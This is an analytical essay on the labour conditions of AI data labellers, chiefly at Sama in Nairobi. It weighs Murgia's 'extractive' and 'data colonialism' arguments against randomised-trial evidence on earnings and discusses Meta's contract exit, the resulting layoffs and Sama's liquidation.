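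OpenAI does not name its labelling contractors, so most of what is known about them comes from journalists and the contractors themselves. One was Scale AI, and in 2023 the Washington Post interviewed 36 of Scale's current and former freelancers in the Philippines. The Post found that pay often fell below the minimum wage and that payments were routinely late or cancelled, according to Columbia Journalism Review. OpenAI wound down its work with Scale in 2025, after Meta bought 49% of the company.

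Mercor, which recruits professionals, is now among OpenAI's suppliers. The Star reported payments to Mercor's contractors that average at least $133 a day each, whereas a junior labeller on OpenAI's toxic-text project took home about $12 for a nine-hour shift. The average covers Mercor's work for all its clients, and pay varies widely between contractors, but it clearly shows that a better-paid tier of data work now exists.

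The Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025) examined Mindrift, a platform that recruits "AI tutors", some with graduate degrees, to correct chatbots' answers. Mindrift posted more than 5,770 job adverts between March and July 2025, with only 238 different job titles. It pays for each task completed accurately and does not guarantee any tasks. Tasneem, a South African tutor, spends much of her day refreshing her screen in case one appears. Blessing, in Nigeria, spent nearly three months on unpaid tests and assessments, then waited another month for work. Mindrift later blocked her account with about $140 still in it.

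The investigation does not link Mindrift's tasks to OpenAI or any other client, so it is evidence about the wider market. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who has studied data work for more than ten years, told the reporters that the move to specialists is partly an illusion, because firms have always hired people with advanced degrees to do simple labelling. Joan Kinyua, the former Sama labeller, agreed, saying that a worker may have a PhD but "you get paid like everybody else".

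We also can't learn much from higher pay for lawyers and doctors about who now reads the kind of text that Sama's workers labelled in 2021. Some of that work may no longer require people. OpenAI said in 2023 that GPT-4 could moderate content about as well as a human. Perrigo thought this would be good news if true, because fewer people would have to see such material, but he pointed out that the workers would lose their jobs.

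## Is AI's supply chain extractive, as she argues?

Murgia is right that data workers have very little bargaining power, and Sama's collapse in 2026 is the clearest evidence. "Extractive" fits less well if it means the work leaves people poorer, because Sama's jobs raised earnings substantially in the Nairobi trial.

Murgia writes that firms like Sama depend on low wages, secrecy and the "extraction of labor from vulnerable communities". Her argument combines four claims:

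- Workers receive a tiny share of the value they help to create.
- They have no say over the work and often do not know who it is for.
- Firms recruit people with few alternatives, who are cheap and in no position to protest.
- Workers train systems that will eventually replace them.

Murgia illustrates the gap in value with a comparison she heard from a woman in Kenya. As Murgia told Iyer, a factory worker in Southeast Asia may stitch a Gucci shoe for $2 an hour without knowing that it will sell for $3,000. Someone else told Murgia that AI was a "$3 trillion shoe". Like the stitcher, a labeller does one small step and never sees the product, so the comparison is about ignorance as well as pay.

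Murgia accepts that jobs for minorities and young people from slums may be uplifting "to a point", but adds that these workers are also inexpensive and have almost no leverage. Miceli told her that the workers depend on the jobs so heavily that they become obedient to the client.

### Data colonialism

Murgia also uses the term "data colonialism", which the academics Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias coined for taking value from people's data in a way they compare to colonial resource extraction. She told Esquire that the resource is now data instead of oil or cotton. She said Silicon Valley firms use people in India, Argentina, Kenya and Bulgaria as "data points" to build systems worth trillions, and those people never see the full benefits.

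This describes the Argentine system for predicting teenage pregnancies better than Koli's job. The Argentine girls supplied the data, whereas Koli sells his time and labels footage from somebody else's car. He also applied for the job, and Sama had applications from 40,000 people on file in 2023.

The colonial comparison is more convincing on control, because foreign companies decide what labellers do and how long the work lasts. Most of the profit also goes abroad. These facts don't by themselves show that labelling resembles colonial rule.

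### A fair wage, paid for by the clients

Murgia asked Iyer why someone in India should earn less for labelling images than someone doing the same job in New Orleans. She wants a fair wage for data work and wants to hold the labelling firms' customers responsible for it, naming Amazon, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. She thinks the wage should differ from what call centres and factories pay. But she gives no figure and does not say whether "fair" means equal pay everywhere or only more than workers get now.

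Her comparison of labellers' wages with the price of a Tesla, or with Elon Musk's wealth, does not help to work out what labellers should be paid. A company's market value reflects the profits investors expect from everything it owns, including its factories, brand and software, and there is no sensible way to divide that value among labels. Suppose a car's vision system needs a million labelled images. The system would be useless with none of them, so together they are worth a great deal, but losing one would make no measurable difference. When many people can supply the next label, its price falls towards what those people could earn elsewhere, however valuable the finished system is.

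That explains the low pay but does not make it fair. It is more useful to compare the pay with what the client pays for an hour of labelling. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the toxic-text project, and a junior labeller took home at most $1.44. Ignoring tax, doubling the labeller's pay would have added about 12% to OpenAI's bill if Sama had passed on only the increase. Raising it to $7.25, the minimum wage in New Orleans, would have added about 46%.

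A client could easily afford the smaller rise. The larger one would weaken the reason for sending work to Nairobi, because a company that must pay the Louisiana rate in Kenya may hire in Louisiana instead. This is the most serious objection to equal pay across countries.

If Kenya alone raised labellers' pay, clients could move the work, as Meta moved its moderation to Ghana. They could not avoid a wage rule this way if it applied to them wherever they bought labels. If the rule required a living wage for each country instead of one wage for the world, labelling would also still cost less in Kenya than in Louisiana. Such a rule would change less than Murgia's question about New Orleans implies, since she already believed that the workers she met earned a living wage.

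Meta told the Associated Press (2026) that its contractors must pay more than the industry standard in the markets where they operate.

### The trial of Sama's jobs

Sama defended its model mainly by pointing to what its workers would otherwise earn. In 2022 it said it had lifted 50,000 people in East Africa out of poverty. That number includes workers' dependants, and Sama knew little about what became of people who left. An outside audit in 2016 found that only 32% of the former workers in Sama's sample had completed its follow-up survey (Vota 2026, *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*), and people who are doing well may be more willing to answer.

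The randomised trial that Muldoon and colleagues cite is better evidence. *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft, 2021) followed 1,115 people who had applied for Sama's free ten-day training course, which ran five hours a day. Applicants were aged 18 to 35 and had a high-school certificate and good English. About 60% had no job before the trial.

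The economists randomly assigned the applicants to three groups. One group received the training and a referral for a job at Sama, but still had to pass its interviews. Another received only the training and could not apply to Sama. The third received neither. Interviewers phoned everyone about 16 months later and again after about two and a half years, when roughly 85% responded.

The table shows the results of the last survey. For the two groups that received training, each figure is the comparison group's average plus the effect that Atkin and his co-authors estimated.

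| Group | People | Monthly earnings (shillings) | Unemployed | Hours worked a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 281 | 13,440 | 30% | 27.3 |
| Training only | 286 | 15,474 | 29% | 28.0 |
| Training and job referral | 548 | 18,413 | 20% | 33.4 |

People with a referral earned 37% more, partly because they worked 22% more hours. Their earnings per hour rose by only about 12%. The differences for training alone were too small to distinguish from chance.

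The average gain understates what a job at Sama was worth, because only half the people with a referral ever worked there. If the whole gain went to that half, each of them earned about 10,000 shillings more a month, or 74% of the comparison group's average. Women with a referral earned 60% more than women in the comparison group, while men with one earned 26% more than men in that group. The referral group also had more savings and rated their lives half a point higher on a ten-point scale. When Kenya introduced Covid-19 restrictions in March 2020, the comparison group's income fell sharply, but the referral group's did not, since Sama's staff could work from home.

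Sama's training was worth little without client work to follow it. After 16 months, people who had only the training were doing slightly worse than people who had received nothing, probably because some were holding out for computer jobs that did not exist. The men later recovered, but the women did not.

Sama defended itself by saying it paid four times the local minimum wage, but Atkin and colleagues put average pay, including benefits, at about 2.5 times the formal minimum.

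### Better off and still underpaid

The trial is strong evidence against the idea that Sama's jobs made people poorer, but not against Murgia's complaint about how the gains are shared. A deal can leave both sides better off and still be unfair if one side is desperate and the other takes nearly all the benefit. Philosophers call this mutually advantageous exploitation. For example, if a man dying of thirst has to give up his house for a bottle of water, the seller has exploited him even though the water saved his life.

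People who think a job is fair if it beats the worker's next best option will side with Sama. Murgia judges fairness by what the client could afford and what it pays others for similar work. Measuring Kenyan earnings can't settle that disagreement, but the trial gives more reason to worry about getting her remedy wrong. If higher wages drove the work away, a typical young applicant in Nairobi would go back to a roughly one-in-three chance of having no job.

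The trial also took place while Sama was growing. Sama had to hire so quickly for one large client contract that, for three months, it required everyone entering the trial for training to receive a job referral too. Former Sama workers still earned more than the comparison group after they left, which suggests that their experience was useful in other jobs. But Vota points out that people who choose to leave are not a random sample, and that they left one at a time. Nobody had tested what happens when more than a thousand people with the same skills lose their jobs together.

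Vota had supported impact sourcing since 2011, but he changed his mind about the buyers. Samasource said in 2017 that donors had heavily subsidised it for eight years. Clients told researchers from Banyan Global, a consultancy, that social impact was "the cherry on top". If so, they valued it but would not choose a supplier because of it, which is a bad sign for any remedy that relies on clients' goodwill.

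### Meta's smart glasses

In late February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, with the Kenyan freelance journalist Naipanoi Lepapa, reported that Sama's labellers were helping to train Meta's AI by watching private footage from its Ray-Ban smart glasses. The labellers told the reporters they had seen bank cards and footage of people undressing, using the toilet and having sex.

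Wearers who opt into sharing data for AI training let people review their recordings, according to Fortune (2026). Many may not have understood this. "I don't think they know, because if they knew they wouldn't be recording," said one worker quoted in PetaPixel's *Disturbing Report Says Workers are Watching Private Footage* (2026). Some workers felt unable to refuse the assignments. They also had no way to flag a clip that seemed to show someone filmed without consent, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw*.

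The case supports Murgia's claim that labellers have no say, although these workers knew who the client was. It fits the idea of data colonialism poorly, because the data came from people who had bought a Meta product, many of them presumably in rich countries, and the workers who viewed it were Kenyan.

Most of the official response concerned the people in the footage. Britain's privacy regulator wrote to Meta, Kenya's data protection commissioner opened an investigation, and an American law firm sued on behalf of consumers, alleging that Meta had falsely advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy". None of these actions addressed the labellers' working conditions.

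### Why Meta left

Less than two months after the report, Meta ended the contract. On 16 April Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi, most of whom worked on the Meta programme. The Next Web reported that they had six days' notice, but The Standard's *1,100 face job losses as Meta severs ties with Kenyan content moderator* (2026) gave the end of April as the date, which would have meant about two weeks' notice.

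Meta said Sama did not meet its standards, without saying which ones. Sama said nobody had told it of any failure. Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, accused Meta of punishing the workers for talking and said the standards were "standards of secrecy". Meta did not respond to that accusation.

The timing fits Wambalo's explanation. It would also fit if Meta dropped Sama because of bad publicity, or because it had found a real failure in how Sama handled private footage. Meta could help settle the question by naming the standard.

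Whatever Meta's motive, Sama lost its largest client, which it had worked for since 2017, according to WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya’s AI Hub* (2026). Sama tried to keep the work but failed, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Sama's country head, Annepeace Alwala, said only that "client programs evolve".

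Murgia had told Iyer that several economists thought this was the time to hold technology companies to account "because they need these people". But that need gives workers leverage only if the companies cannot easily get the same work from someone else. Events in Nairobi showed that Meta needed people to label its footage but could do without Sama and its workers there.

### The liquidation and the cost of lawsuits

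Perrigo (9 November 2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama was winding down its operations and selling its assets. He had seen a letter to creditors in which the company cited lawsuits.

Lawsuits probably contributed. The moderators who sued in 2023 sought $1.6bn, according to the Associated Press, or more than $8m for each of about 185 people. No court is known to have awarded them anything, but a company has to pay lawyers while a case is pending, and a claim of that size would frighten most lenders and buyers.

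Still, the letter is Sama's own explanation, and a failing company has reason to blame its opponents. Sama had lost its largest client seven months earlier. The 1,108 redundancies in April followed Meta's decision, and neither company blamed the lawsuits for them, so it would be wrong to attribute those redundancies to the moderators' cases. The cases may have led to job losses among the staff who remained, and may have made it harder for Sama to replace Meta's business.

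Litigation could also discourage other clients from sending work to Kenya. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, explains that the High Court held it had jurisdiction in the case over Facebook's part in Ethiopia's civil war because Facebook was running a content review centre in Nairobi when the claimants filed. A company that keeps such work out of Kenya may be harder to sue there. Keeping the work out would hurt future applicants for labelling jobs, who have done nothing to cause it.

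This supports making clients share liability more than it supports stopping the lawsuits. If the claims are sound, whoever harmed the moderators should pay. Sama went bankrupt, whereas Meta could pay even a large award. If a client can escape liability by leaving, it has little reason to check on its contractor, and the workers may win a judgment against a company that has no money to pay it.

### Workers' organisations and the Kenyan government

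In May 2023, moderators who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT met in Nairobi and voted to form the African Content Moderators Union. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reported that they wanted technology companies to face up to the human cost of the work.

Labellers have since formed their own group, the Data Labelers Association, led by Joan Kinyua. These organisations have made the work much more visible, which was one of Murgia's aims, but they have had less success in bargaining. Sama never recognised a union, and since its liquidation workers can no longer bargain with it.

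Sama's earlier treatment of Motaung shows how a client can affect workers' organising without intervening in it. According to Vota, Sama wrote in Motaung's dismissal letter that his actions had put its relationship with Facebook at great risk. Even if Sama dismissed him for bullying and coercing colleagues, as it maintains, a contractor with one dominant client has a strong reason to fear anything that might upset that client.

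When Iyer asked whether data workers were forming unions, Murgia answered by talking about drivers and delivery riders. She was encouraged by the British Supreme Court's ruling that Uber drivers are workers, with rights such as holiday pay, and hoped such changes would spread. But Uber needs drivers in London to serve passengers there, so it has to accept British law or leave the market, whereas a company that buys labels can move the work to another country and keep all its customers. Labellers would need agreements that cover several countries, or rules in the countries where the clients are based.

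The workers can expect limited help from Kenya's government. In an opinion piece, Gathimba argues that the government is "hungry for outsourcing jobs" and has effectively taken Meta's side. Ministers have good reason to want more formal jobs with health insurance, which are rare in Kenya. J-PAL's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya* puts unemployment among jobseekers aged 20 to 24 at 16% in late 2019, three times the national rate, and the informal sector's share of employment at nearly 84% in 2018. The courts and the data protection commissioner have been more willing than the government to confront Meta.

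### Are labellers training their replacements?

Murgia writes that the dozens of workers she met were being paid "to hasten their own obsolescence", and that none of them knew it. For most of the labelling she saw, this confuses the labellers with the people whose jobs AI might replace. Koli's labels are used to train a car to recognise pedestrians, and if the car works well enough to drive itself, it will take work from taxi drivers, not from Koli.

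A labeller's job is at risk when a model trained on earlier labels can mark new images well enough that people only need to correct its mistakes. Each image then takes less human time, although the client may respond by ordering more images. Murgia seems to have expected this, since she also told Iyer that there would be "a huge appetite for more labelling". Both predictions can be right if software takes over old tasks while companies keep inventing new ones.

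Demand for human data work has lasted so far. Until April 2026 Meta was paying for more than a thousand people in one Nairobi office, and neither Meta nor Sama gave automation as the reason for the redundancies. Mercor's revenue was growing fast in the same months. But most of the new money goes to professionals, which does little for a school-leaver from Kibera whose experience is in drawing boxes around cars. Murgia's description of people training their own replacements fits those professionals better than it fitted the labellers she met.
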